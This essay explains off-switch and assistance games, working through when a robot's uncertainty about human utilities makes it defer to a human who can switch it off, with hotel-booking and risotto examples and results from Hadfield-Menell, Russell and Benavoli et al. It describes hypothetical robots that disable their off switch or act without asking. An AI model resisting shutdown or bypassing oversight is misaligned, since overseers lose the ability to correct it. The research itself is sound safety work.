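# Can a robot's prior over human utilities make it defer to humans by default?

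## What a prior over human utilities is, and why it affects deference

Utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome. If Alice would rather sleep in a quiet hotel than a noisy one, the quiet hotel has the higher utility for her. If doing nothing is set at zero, an outcome that is worse for her than doing nothing has a negative utility. *If We Succeed*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth century replaced external measures of value, such as money, with this internal one. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The expected utility of a plan is the sum of the utilities of its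 possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A plan with equal chances of an outcome with utility 20 and one with utility −10 has an expected utility of 5.

A machine that acts on Alice's behalf does not know her utilities, but it can represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the values they might take. Its prior is the distribution it holds before it has any evidence from her. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new distribution, the posterior, by raising or lowering the probability of each candidate value according to how likely the evidence would be if that value were correct.

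If a robot could learn nothing more before acting, most of the detail in its prior would not affect its choice. A robot with a prior spread evenly from −40 to 60 would make the same choice as one certain that the utility is 10, because the average is 10 in both cases. The spread starts to matter when the robot can learn from the human before it acts, for example by asking her permission.

### The assistance game

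In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell objects that people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to prevent interference. In his lecture slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has reason to disable its off switch.

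Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles instead. The robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour, which Russell interprets broadly to include commands, requests and inaction.

The assistance game turns these principles into a mathematical model. A human and a robot share one goal, the human's utility, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over that utility and updates it as the two interact. Some papers use an older name for the model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from their behavior. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the model with Russell and others, explained the word "cooperative" in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan.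 A robot that watched a person's morning routine and adopted the goal behind it as its own would wash its own face and try to drink coffee, whereas a robot playing an assistance game would get the person's coffee ready while they wash.

Russell's principles require the robot to be uncertain, but they leave open which of the endlessly many uncertain priors it should have.

### The off-switch game

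*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single round to study one decision. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the human is U, which the human knows and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human and act at once, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. The payoffs below are the human's utilities, which are also the robot's payoffs because its goal is to serve her.

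| Robot's choice | If the human would switch it off | If the human would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the model lets the robot ignore its owner because measuring the robot's incentive to accept oversight requires an option without oversight for comparison. This incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better of acting and switching off, given the robot's beliefs. A robot that maximises expected utility defers when Δ is positive and doesn't when Δ is negative.

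In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth works through an example from Russell's book that shows how a robot's prior affects its decision. Rob is Alice's AI assistant and must decide whether to book her an expensive hotel. Rob's prior for the utility of the booking is uniform from −40 to 60, so every value in that range is equally likely. The average is 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob should book if those are the only two options.

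Suppose instead that Rob asks Alice, and that she approves the booking exactly when its utility to her is not negative. Values from 0 to 60 make up 60% of the range, so Rob expects a yes with probability 0.6, and the hotel's average utility in those cases is 30. With probability 0.4 she says no, Rob does nothing, and the utility is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 without asking, so Δ is 8.

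Asking is worth 8 more than booking outright because it avoids the bookings Alice would have refused. The hotel's average utility is 30 in the 60% of cases where she would say yes and −20 in the 40% where she would say no. These averages are also the means of Rob's posterior after a yes and after a no. Booking outright is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 18 − 8 = 10, while asking avoids the loss of 8 and is worth 18.

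Alice's answer does this only because it carries information about her utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the point by comparing the human with lightning. If Rob's proposal still went through 60% of the time, but at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than booking is worth. The approval rate would be the same, but a refusal would no longer be linked to the hotel being bad.

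In 1967, I. J. Good proved a theorem about what decision theorists call the value of information. Under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of someone about to make a choice. At worst it leaves the choice unchanged, and sometimes it leads to a better one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the robot's reasoning is exactly analogous to this. Neth accepts the analogy only in part and doubts that Good's assumptions will hold for AI systems.

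The value of the information depends on the prior. Neth also considers a Rob who is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, with a uniform prior from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but Δ has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. For any uniform prior from −a to b, where b is at least as large as a, a refusal has probability a/(a + b) and avoids an average loss of a/2, so Δ = a²/(2(a + b)). Δ depends mostly on how far the prior extends below zero. If it does not extend below zero, Δ is 0 and Rob gains nothing by asking.

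### Rational humans, noisy humans and common knowledge

Alice in the hotel example is rational in the narrow sense used in the off-switch game, meaning that she approves an action exactly when its utility to her is not negative. Real people misjudge an action's utility, and some should not have access to the off switch at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

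The milder model is the noisy human, who sometimes chooses wrongly, and more often when little is at stake. She approves an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy she is. With β = 10, Alice would approve a hotel with utility −1 almost half the time, but one with utility −40 less than 2% of the time. She becomes rational as β approaches zero, and her probability of approving any action approaches 1/2 as β grows without limit.

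With this noisy Alice (β = 10) in the hotel example, asking her is worth about 16.5 under the prior from −40 to 60, still well above the 10 for booking. Under the prior from −10 to 90, asking is worth about 39.5 and booking is worth 40. So Rob should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second, even though only the prior differs and Alice is equally reliable in both.

Deferring can have lower expected utility than booking outright, even though Alice's noisy answer gives Rob some information, because Rob must decide before she answers whether to be bound by what she says. Under the more confident prior, the hotel's average utility is still slightly positive after Alice refuses it, because so many of her refusals would be mistakes. If Rob could hear her refusal and then disregard it, he would book the hotel anyway, but deferring rules that out.

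These calculations also assume that each side knows certain things about the other. Rob's estimate of 18 depends on knowing the rule Alice uses to answer. Game theorists usually go further and assume common knowledge. If Rob's prior is common knowledge, Alice knows that it runs from −40 to 60, Rob knows that she knows this, and so on without end. In the one-round hotel game, a rational Alice doesn't need to know Rob's prior, because her best reply depends only on her own utility. In longer games, she may choose her early actions partly to teach Rob, and then her best choice depends on what Rob believed at the start.

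The off-switch game also assumes that the human's utility is drawn from the robot's prior. The robot does not know what this particular customer wants, but its prior is correct about customers as a whole. Everyone could know the prior even if it were wrong about them, so this is a separate assumption.

### The open question

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuilt the off-switch game so that the robot learns from a set of preferences the human has stated. They proved that when the human is noisy, a robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her utility. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though, as the Rob who books without asking shows. Which kinds of uncertainty are enough remains an open problem, which they set out in three parts at the end of the paper.

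They want to know how their results depend on the choice of prior. They also concede that they assumed the prior is common knowledge, which they think is unlikely in real applications. They ask whether knowledge of human utility could help in designing "priors that inherently favour deferring to humans", which they consider particularly important where the stakes are high. The last question assumes that a designer can know something about human utilities in general while the robot does not know the utilities of the person in front of it. That seems reasonable, though how much a designer could know is far from obvious.

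Russell listed how to formulate the machine's initial uncertainty among the key questions for every area of AI that gives up fixed objectives. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that much of the analysis of assistance games lacked a rigorous way of developing priors. For a product with many users, Hadfield-Menell would fit the prior to data about them. For a worst-case analysis, he said the set of possible utilities should be as broad as possible. These two methods could produce very different robots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them, so a designer can't simply make every prior as wide as possible.

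In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon extended the model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They still assume that the prior is common knowledge, and the future work they propose is on other topics, such as games with several humans and machines. Their paper therefore adds little to what the earlier paper said about priors.

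Whether a prior can make a robot defer "by default" depends on which kind of deference is meant. Filan distinguished calculated deference, where the robot weighs how informative the human's objection is against its own confidence, from uncalculated deference, where it complies even if it expects the result to be bad. He was nervous about calculated deference, since the robot's calculation may be wrong and some mistakes cannot be undone. A prior alone can produce only calculated deference, because a robot that maximises expected utility defers only when its probabilities make deferring the best option.

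Within calculated deference, "by default" could mean that the robot defers before it has any evidence. This depends only on the prior, and Rob's prior from −40 to 60 meets the condition if Alice is rational. "By default" could also mean that the robot keeps deferring unless it gets strong evidence that it shouldn't. This is harder to achieve because it depends on how quickly the posterior moves away from the prior. Suppose that interrupting Alice lowers her utility by 1. Rob should ask at first, since Δ is 8 before subtracting that loss. Rob then learns from her past trips that no hotel of this sort is worse for her than −10, so the posterior runs from −10 to 60. Δ falls to about 0.7, which is less than the loss from interrupting her, so from then on Rob should book without asking.

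## A bell-curve prior in the off-switch game

Rob's priors in the hotel example were flat between two limits, which kept the arithmetic short. People more often describe uncertainty about a number with a normal distribution, the bell curve. It has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures its spread. About two thirds of the probability lies within σ of μ. With a bell curve, a designer can change how unsure the robot is (σ) without changing how good it expects the action to be (μ), and can calculate how large σ must be for the robot to defer.

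Whatever the shape of the prior, the incentive to defer follows from the payoffs of the off-switch game. Let π(U) be the probability that the human approves an action of utility U, and let E[...] stand for an average over the robot's prior. On average, deferring is worth E[π(U)U], acting is worth μ and switching off is worth 0. Therefore

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(μ, 0),

where max(μ, 0) is the larger of μ and 0. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the robot needs the option of switching itself off. Without it, a robot whose real goal was to be off might defer only because the human alone could press the switch, and the model would count that as accepting oversight.

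### Deferring to a rational human

Deferring to a rational human gives a different result from acting only when she refuses, and it then replaces a loss with 0. Averaged over the prior, the gain is Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], where the vertical bar means "given that". Deferring gives a different result from switching off only when she approves, and the average gain is Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Δ is the smaller of these two gains because it compares deferring with the robot's best alternative. In the hotel example, the gains are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 8.

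Neither amount can be negative, so deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off. This is the first half of Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The theorem adds that Δ is strictly positive if the prior gives some probability to positive utilities and some to negative ones. If the prior gives a probability of at least ε to utilities below −c, where c is a positive number, then deferring beats acting by at least cε. The same argument with utilities above c shows that deferring beats switching off. The advantage is positive however small ε is. A robot that is 99.9% sure its plan is good still has a reason to ask, because if a rational human objects, the plan must be bad.

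A normal prior gives some probability to both positive and negative utilities, so a robot with one always has an incentive to defer to a rational human. That incentive, Δ, can be tiny. With μ = 1, it is about 0.40 when σ is 2 and 0.08 when σ is 1, but only 0.004 when σ is 0.5. In that last case, the robot would act alone if interrupting the human lowered her utility by 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for a range of normal priors and found that it grows with σ and shrinks as the mean moves away from 0 in either direction. A strongly negative mean weakens the incentive because the robot is almost sure that it should switch itself off, and the human's answer is unlikely to change that.

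As σ shrinks to 0, the robot becomes certain that the utility is some number u. Then Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u is positive, and Δ = uπ(u) if u is negative. (The 2016 version of the paper swaps these two cases; Hadfield-Menell corrects them in the thesis.) Neither expression can be above 0. If the robot is certain the hotel is worth 10 and Alice is noisy with β = 10, she approves with probability 0.73 and each mistaken refusal loses 10, so Δ is about −2.7. It rises to 0 only if she never makes a mistake about this booking. In general, when the robot is certain of the utility, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational (Corollary 1).

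Deferring is "optimal" here only in the sense that it ties for best. If the robot is certain that its action is good and the human is rational, the robot would do just as well by acting without asking, so even a slight inconvenience could lead it not to ask.

The corollary depends on what the robot believes, even if it is wrong, so a robot that is wrongly certain that a harmful action is worth 10 reasons just like one that is correctly certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the off switch would still be useful if the robot knew the human's utility function exactly, since the robot might not know some fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous. U is the utility of what actually happens, so a robot that knows exactly what Alice likes in a hotel, but not whether the hotel's heating works, should still have a wide prior over U.

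### Deferring to a noisy human

For a noisy human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a normal prior and proved, as Theorem 2, that

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the probability of approval rises with utility, and E[π′] is its average over the prior. |μ| is the absolute value of the mean. C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done on its own. A correction is a refusal if μ is positive, because the robot would have acted, and an approval if μ is negative, because it would have switched itself off.

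The proof uses Stein's lemma, by which the covariance of π(U) and U equals σ²E[π′] if U is normally distributed. (This follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the bell curve at U is its height times −(U − μ)/σ².) The covariance is positive if she tends to approve better actions more often. Deferring is worth E[π(U)U], which equals μE[π] plus the covariance, or μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the robot compares this with μ, the value of acting. The difference is σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she refuses. If μ is negative, the robot compares it with 0, and the difference is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C), because μE[π] = −|μ|Pr(C).

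So the robot would lose |μ|Pr(C) by deferring if her corrections came at random, and it gains σ²E[π′] because they don't. The same split works for any prior if the covariance replaces σ²E[π′]. In the hotel example with a rational Alice, the robot would lose 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she refused at random 40% of the time. The covariance is 12, so Δ is 12 − 4 = 8, as before. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) calculate the robot's best action for arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, without assuming a bell curve.

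If approval has nothing to do with utility, the slope is 0 and deferring can at best tie with the robot's other options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is essentially the situation in an earlier model of shutdown by Nate Soares and others (2015), where the best result was a robot indifferent to being switched off. If the human were so confused that she tended to approve worse actions more often, the slope would be negative and the robot would never defer.

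For the noisy human in the hotel example, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. The average slope is small when β is large, because she is close to guessing. The average is also small when π is close to 0 or 1 over nearly the whole prior, because the robot learns little from an answer it could already predict. The toddler in the self-driving car has a large β, and the car is already confident that it should drive to preschool, so both σ and the average slope are small.

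If the prior's mean is exactly 0, the robot expects acting to be no better or worse than switching off, so random corrections don't lower its expected utility. It therefore defers to any human who is even slightly more likely to approve actions with higher utility, however noisy her decisions are.

### How wide the prior must be

The averages in Theorem 2 have no simple formula for the noisy human used so far, but they can be calculated exactly for a slightly different one. Suppose she sees the utility U plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and approves if what she sees is not negative. She then approves with probability Φ(U/s), where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. A larger s makes her noisier. Benavoli and colleagues use the same kind of human, with a separate error for each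 of the two options she compares.

Let τ = √(σ² + s²), and let φ be the height of the standard bell curve. Then E[π′] = φ(μ/τ)/τ and Pr(C) = Φ(−|μ|/τ), so the payoffs of the game give

Δ = (σ²/τ)φ(μ/τ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/τ).

With μ = 1 and s = 1, the results are as follows.

| Spread of the prior (σ) | Gain from her information | Cost of random corrections | Δ | Δ if she were rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
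| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The robot starts to defer when σ reaches about 1.07. Below that, it acts without asking because it expects her mistaken refusals to do more harm than her justified ones do good. Widening the prior also makes refusals more likely, from 19% in the top row to 33% in the bottom row, but the gain from her information grows much faster than the harm.

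Whether the robot defers depends only on the ratios between μ, σ and s. If the hotel is worth 10 on average and Alice's error has a standard deviation of 10, the threshold for σ is 10.7. With μ = 1, halving the human's noise from s = 1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold to about 0.74, and doubling it to 2 raises the threshold to about 1.54. A robot that expects more from the action must also have a wider prior to defer. With μ = 2 and s = 1, the threshold is about 1.49.

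Raising the stakes can also change the decision. In the top row, where σ is half of μ, the robot acts alone. If both are multiplied by ten, to μ = 10 and σ = 5, while her error stays at 1, Δ rises to about 0.04 and the robot defers. Her mistakes now mostly concern actions that hardly matter either way, while her justified refusals prevent much larger losses. This is encouraging for anyone who wants deference most when stakes are high, but it depends on her error staying the same size as the stakes grow. If her error grows in proportion to the stakes, the robot acts alone again.

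### The designer's problem

So far the robot's prior has matched the true distribution of the human's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop that assumption when they consider a designer programming a robot for a customer the designer has never met. Market research shows how the action's utility varies across customers, which gives the correct prior. The customer can also provide a rough estimate of her own utility before the robot decides. If the robot combines the prior and the estimate by Bayes' rule, σ is the spread of the resulting posterior when the robot chooses whether to defer.

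The designer could make the robot less certain than it should be, for example by programming it to treat customers' estimates as less accurate than they are. It would then learn less from each estimate and defer more readily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect on customers, assuming bell curves for both the population and the errors. The game's average utility was highest when the robot's spread equalled that of the correct posterior. With a wider spread, Δ kept rising but customers' utility fell.

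In the worked example, the loss comes from giving the robot the wrong σ. Suppose that the correct values are μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and s = 1. Acting is then worth 1 on average and deferring only 0.87. If the designer makes the robot believe that σ is 2, the robot defers and expects to do 0.32 better by deferring, but customers do 0.13 worse than if it had acted. If σ is really 2 and the robot believes it is 0.5, the robot acts and misses the 0.32 gain from deferring.

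Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a given level of deference sacrifices more value when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex. Part of the reason is that the robot uses the same beliefs to decide whether to defer and what to propose. Suppose market research shows that customers on average value a central hotel at 10 and a quiet one at 0, each with a standard deviation of 20. One customer roughly estimates that the central hotel is worth 0 to her and the quiet one 20, and the errors in such estimates also have a standard deviation of 20. Bayes' rule then gives equal weight to the market research and her estimates, so the robot values the central hotel at 5 and the quiet one at 10, and proposes the quiet one.

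Now the designer tells the robot that the variance of the errors (the square of their standard deviation) is three times as large. The weight on her estimates falls to a quarter, and the robot values the central hotel at 7.5 and the quiet one at 5. The spread of its beliefs rises from about 14 to 17, which makes it more willing to ask, but it now asks about the wrong hotel. If she refuses, the game ends and she gets no hotel. The robot could not have made this mistake if only one hotel had been on offer.

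The introduction to the 2016 version of the paper states that complete uncertainty seems to provide the largest margin of safety but makes the robot useless. The introduction to the version published in 2017 omits that passage and keeps only the milder conclusion that machines should have an appropriate level of uncertainty.

### Making the prior wide on purpose

For any mean μ and any fixed amount of human noise s, a designer can make the robot defer in this game, at least at the moment it decides, by giving it a prior with a large enough spread σ. As σ grows with μ and s fixed, the gain from the human's information eventually grows like 0.4σ, while the loss from random corrections never exceeds half of |μ|. But unless people's utilities really vary that much, this means giving the robot beliefs that the designer knows to be wrong.

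A prior widened for this purpose also makes the robot defer to people it shouldn't. For example, a very noisy human with s = 10 approves an action worth exactly 1 only 54% of the time. Yet if μ = 1, a robot whose σ is above about 3.5 will let her decide, because it is so uncertain about the action's utility that even her answer is useful. If the correct σ is 0.5, letting her decide reduces the average utility from 1 to 0.55. As in the toddler problem, a designer who widens the prior until the robot defers to most adults may find that it defers to toddlers too.

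Changing what the robot believes about the human can also make it defer. With μ = 1, σ = 0.8 and s = 1, the robot acts alone, but it defers if it believes that s is 0.5. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell about deliberately adjusting the robot's uncertainty, which seemed at odds with using the model purely for analysis. Hadfield-Menell described a designer who doesn't know how noisy people are and must choose whether to risk overestimating or underestimating the noise. He leaned towards assuming that people are more reliable than they are, but he was not sure, because giving control to someone who then makes a serious mistake is also harmful.

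*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar trade-off in a repeated game where the robot hears an order and then decides whether to follow it. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model that acts on its posterior never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the human is rational, and the more mistakes she makes, the more the independent robot eventually gains. They still recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now, because a robot's model of something as complicated as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong.

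That seems to be the best argument for a prior somewhat wider than the market research supports. A designer who doubts the research has a reason to widen the prior, and widening it to reflect honest doubt doesn't make it inaccurate. The structure of the game also gives the argument some support, because a human can still approve an action after a robot defers unnecessarily but can't stop an action the robot has already taken. This difference affects expected utility only through the prior, which must give enough probability to sufficiently bad actions for it to matter.

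*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result depends on the robot already trying to maximise the human's utility, and that getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem. A robot with some other goal could be extremely unsure about her utility and have no reason to ask.

Even with the right goal, widening the prior has a limited effect once the robot has heard from the customer. Suppose the designer makes the prior extremely wide but leaves the robot with correct beliefs about the errors in customers' estimates. After one estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 20, the robot's spread cannot be more than 20, however wide its prior was. If the customer's estimate is 40, and her answers at the switch have a separate error with the same standard deviation, the robot would need a spread of about 30 to defer, so it books the hotel without asking. To make it ask,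 the designer would have to program it to trust the customer's estimate less than it should, as the designer considers doing in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper.

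## A prior over whole utility functions, updated from stated preferences

So far the robot has been unsure about one number, the utility of a single proposal. But a robot that helps someone over a long period will consider many proposals, and what it learns about one should affect its beliefs about others. If Alice turns down a hotel because of street noise, Rob should become more doubtful about the hotel next door. To make such inferences, Rob needs a prior over her whole utility function, which assigns a utility to every possible act. Benavoli and colleagues include such a prior in their version of the off-switch game.

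### The off-switch game with a message

Their version is a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message before the other moves. It has four steps.

1. Nature, the game theorist's name for chance, draws the human's utility function from the prior, along with the random errors she will make.
2. The human sends the robot a list of choices, each stating which of two acts she prefers.
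3. The robot updates its prior by Bayes' rule. It then considers a new act x and the status quo o, and it can carry out x, do nothing (which leaves o in place) or defer.
4. If the robot defers, she compares x with o, again with some error, and either approves x or switches the robot off.

The fourth step is an addition to the standard signalling game, which ends with the receiver's move. The prior and the typical size of the human's errors are common knowledge. In equilibrium, the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and each player makes the best moves available given the other's strategy. Benavoli and colleagues object that the robot does not learn this way in the earlier game-theoretic model by Wängberg and colleagues, and that the irrational human in that model minimises her own utility.

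They proved that the human cannot gain by misstating her preferences, because the robot shares her goal and a misled robot may pick the worse act. The exception is a noisy human who mistakenly thinks o is better than x and would want the robot to think so too. They expect this strategy to fail when the players interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to future work.

### A Gaussian process over risotto recipes

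In the example, a cook wants a good risotto, and only the amount of butter varies, from 1 to 9 units. Her taste is a curve over that range. The robot sees only her choices, not the curve. For example, it sees that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and 1 unit to 9.

The robot's prior over possible curves is a Gaussian process, which extends the bell curve from single numbers to functions. For any finite set of recipes, the utilities jointly follow a normal distribution. The designer specifies a mean function, which gives the expected utility of each recipe, and a kernel K(z, z′), which gives the covariance between the utilities of recipes z and z′. K(z, z) is therefore the variance for recipe z alone. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

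K(z, z′) = v exp(−(z − z′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where v is the variance and ℓ is the length-scale. If two recipes are much less than one length-scale apart, the robot expects them to have similar utilities. If they are several length-scales apart, learning about one tells the robot almost nothing about the other.

Each choice the cook states rules out the curves that disagree with it, or makes them less probable if she makes errors. After thirty choices, the robot's average posterior curve implies the same preferences as her true curve, but not the same utilities. The exact posterior is slightly skewed, so Benavoli and colleagues approximate it with another Gaussian process to obtain formulas.

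### When this robot defers

Their Lemma 4.1 gives the expected utility of each of the robot's three options. The formulas are long, but they simplify because only the difference in utility between x and o affects the decision. Under the robot's posterior, that difference is normally distributed with some mean m and with variance

q² = K(x, x) + K(o, o) − 2K(x, o),

where K is now the posterior kernel. This is the bell-curve case from the previous section, so the same formula gives Δ, with m in place of μ and q in place of σ. Because the human misjudges each act separately, s², the variance of her error in the comparison, is twice the variance of a single error. (Benavoli and colleagues corrected a formula for her stated choices in December 2025 that had left out this doubling.)

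Proposition 4.1 then covers four cases.

| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties for best | Deferring is always optimal |
| Noisy human | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal only if Δ is not negative |

These results agree with what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found for a single action. Here, though, the robot's uncertainty is whatever remains after it has learned from real preference data, so a designer can no longer set it directly.

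Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for messages, proportional to their length. The human has already sent her list of choices by the time the robot decides, so the penalty for that list is the same for all three options. Deferring requires one more message. A robot that is certain of her utilities therefore never defers, even to a rational human, because the extra penalty turns the tie in the top left of the table into a loss. An uncertain robot defers only if Δ is at least as large as the expected penalty for the extra message. Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values her off switch not to penalise the robot for contacting her.

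### The kernel as a design choice

Two designers can agree on the mean and variance of each act's utility and still build robots that behave differently. Suppose m = 1, each of the human's errors has a standard deviation of 1, and the utilities of x and o each have a variance of 4. The robot's decision then depends on the correlation between the two utilities.

| Correlation between x and o | q² | Δ |
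|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.58 |

With a correlation of 0.9, if x is bad, o is probably almost as bad, so there is little to gain from letting the human choose between them, and the robot carries out x without asking. It starts to defer when the correlation falls below about 0.79.

The length-scale of the squared-exponential kernel sets this correlation. Suppose the robot proposes one more unit of butter than the cook's usual recipe calls for, and m and the variances are the same as in the table. If the length-scale is 1, the correlation is 0.61, Δ is 0.17 and the robot asks. If the length-scale is 2, the correlation is 0.88, Δ is −0.10 and the robot goes ahead without asking.

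Choosing a long length-scale means assuming that small changes to an outcome have little effect on its utility. That seems reasonable for a little extra butter in a meal, but not for a trace of peanut when the person eating it has an allergy. The meals with and without peanut would be almost identical in most numerical descriptions of a recipe, so a smooth kernel would make the robot confident that they are about equally good.

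One remedy is to give every act an extra component of utility that is independent of all the others. In the first row of the table, adding such a component with a variance of 0.5 to each act raises q² from 0.8 to 1.8 and Δ from −0.12 to 0.02, which is just enough for the robot to ask. The human's stated choices about other acts cannot reduce this extra variance for an act she has never compared with anything. The component therefore comes closer to a prior that favours deferring than a larger v does, since learning can remove the effect of a large v. But the robot will also ask about small changes, such as a pinch more salt, and if the human's tastes are smooth, the extra questions will do her more harm than good, as in the designer's problem. Benavoli and colleagues suggest methods for estimating quantities within known limits as a possible way to design priors, but they do not propose this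 component.

Whether the robot defers also depends on how it picks its proposals. In their December paper, Benavoli and colleagues compare several rules. Under the "natural" rule, the robot proposes the act x for which the better of x and o has the highest expected utility. Under the "corporate" rule, it proposes the act the human is most likely to approve. (The name refers to companies that earn more when customers use their AI systems more often.) Suppose the robot can choose between two new recipes, one from the first row of the table and one from the last, and has the same prior under both rules. Under the natural rule, it proposes the uncorrelated recipe, which is more likely to be much better than the status quo, and then defers. Under the corporate rule, it picks the correlated recipe, which the human would approve 72% of the time rather than 62%, and carries it out without asking.

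### What her choices can correct

The robot learns most about acts similar to those compared in the stated choices. With a squared-exponential kernel, a recipe several length-scales away from any the cook has compared keeps almost exactly the mean and variance that the designer gave it. The designer's assumptions about x therefore still largely determine whether the robot asks about the least familiar proposals.

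The overall level of her utilities can't be inferred from her choices, since adding 10 to all of them would change none of her preferences. The level doesn't affect m or q² either, so it would be harmless if messages carried no penalty. But Benavoli and colleagues set the penalty for a message to a fraction of the absolute value of the status quo's utility. Suppose that fraction is 0.1 in the uncorrelated case, where Δ is 0.58 before penalties. If the robot's mean for the status quo is 0, the penalty for the extra message is about 0.16 on average and the robot defers. If the designer had added 10 to the whole mean function, the penalty would be 1 and the robot would act alone. No choice the human could state would correct this, so a designer should measure the burden of interrupting her in some other way, for example against an act she would accept as compensation.

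A more serious problem is that if the human makes no errors, her choices reveal only how she ranks the acts, not how much is at stake. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that x is better than o by 1, and a 10% chance that it is worse. The robot expects her to make the same choices whether "worse" means a loss of 1 or a loss of 20. Yet Δ is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If interrupting her lowers her utility by 0.2, the robot acts alone in the first case and asks in the second.

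The human's errors give the robot some information about the stakes, because she errs less often when the difference in utility between two acts is large. But her error rate is already close to zero at moderate differences. If the error in her estimate of each act's utility has a standard deviation of 1, she picks the better act 99.98% of the time when the difference is 5, and practically always when it is 50. The robot could not distinguish a bad outcome from a disaster by observing a few dozen choices, so its estimate of how bad disasters are comes almost entirely from its prior.

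In other respects, the data can quickly overwhelm the prior. Suppose the prior treats x and o symmetrically, so that m starts at 0, and the human's message includes a comparison of the two. If she has said once that she prefers x and then refuses it at the switch, her two answers cancel and m returns to 0, so deferring is worth exactly as much as acting. If she has said twice that she prefers x, the robot would still favour x after a refusal, so it acts without asking. Both results hold however wide the prior is, because a wider prior also makes the robot draw stronger conclusions from what she has already said.

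The kernel's length-scale and variance stay fixed throughout the game. A designer could instead let the robot learn them from the human's choices, but that would require a prior over them too.

### A thousand simulated people

Calculating the posterior is the hardest step for the robot, so Benavoli and colleagues tested whether shortcuts would change its decisions. They ran 1,000 simulations. In each one they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process with mean zero, a squared-exponential kernel, and a random length-scale and variance. They used it to generate 30 noisy preferences, and then calculated what the robot would do under four methods:

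- A point estimate finds the single most probable utility function and ignores the rest, as an ordinary neural network would.
- Laplace's approximation puts a bell curve around that most probable function, with a width that depends on how sharply the probability falls away from it.
- Expectation propagation fits a Gaussian process by matching the mean and variance of the posterior.
- The most expensive method samples from the exact, skewed posterior.

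The point-estimate robot never deferred. The other three robots made similar decisions, and the one that sampled from the exact posterior came closest to the optimal decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a rough estimate of uncertainty is much better than none, and that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty.

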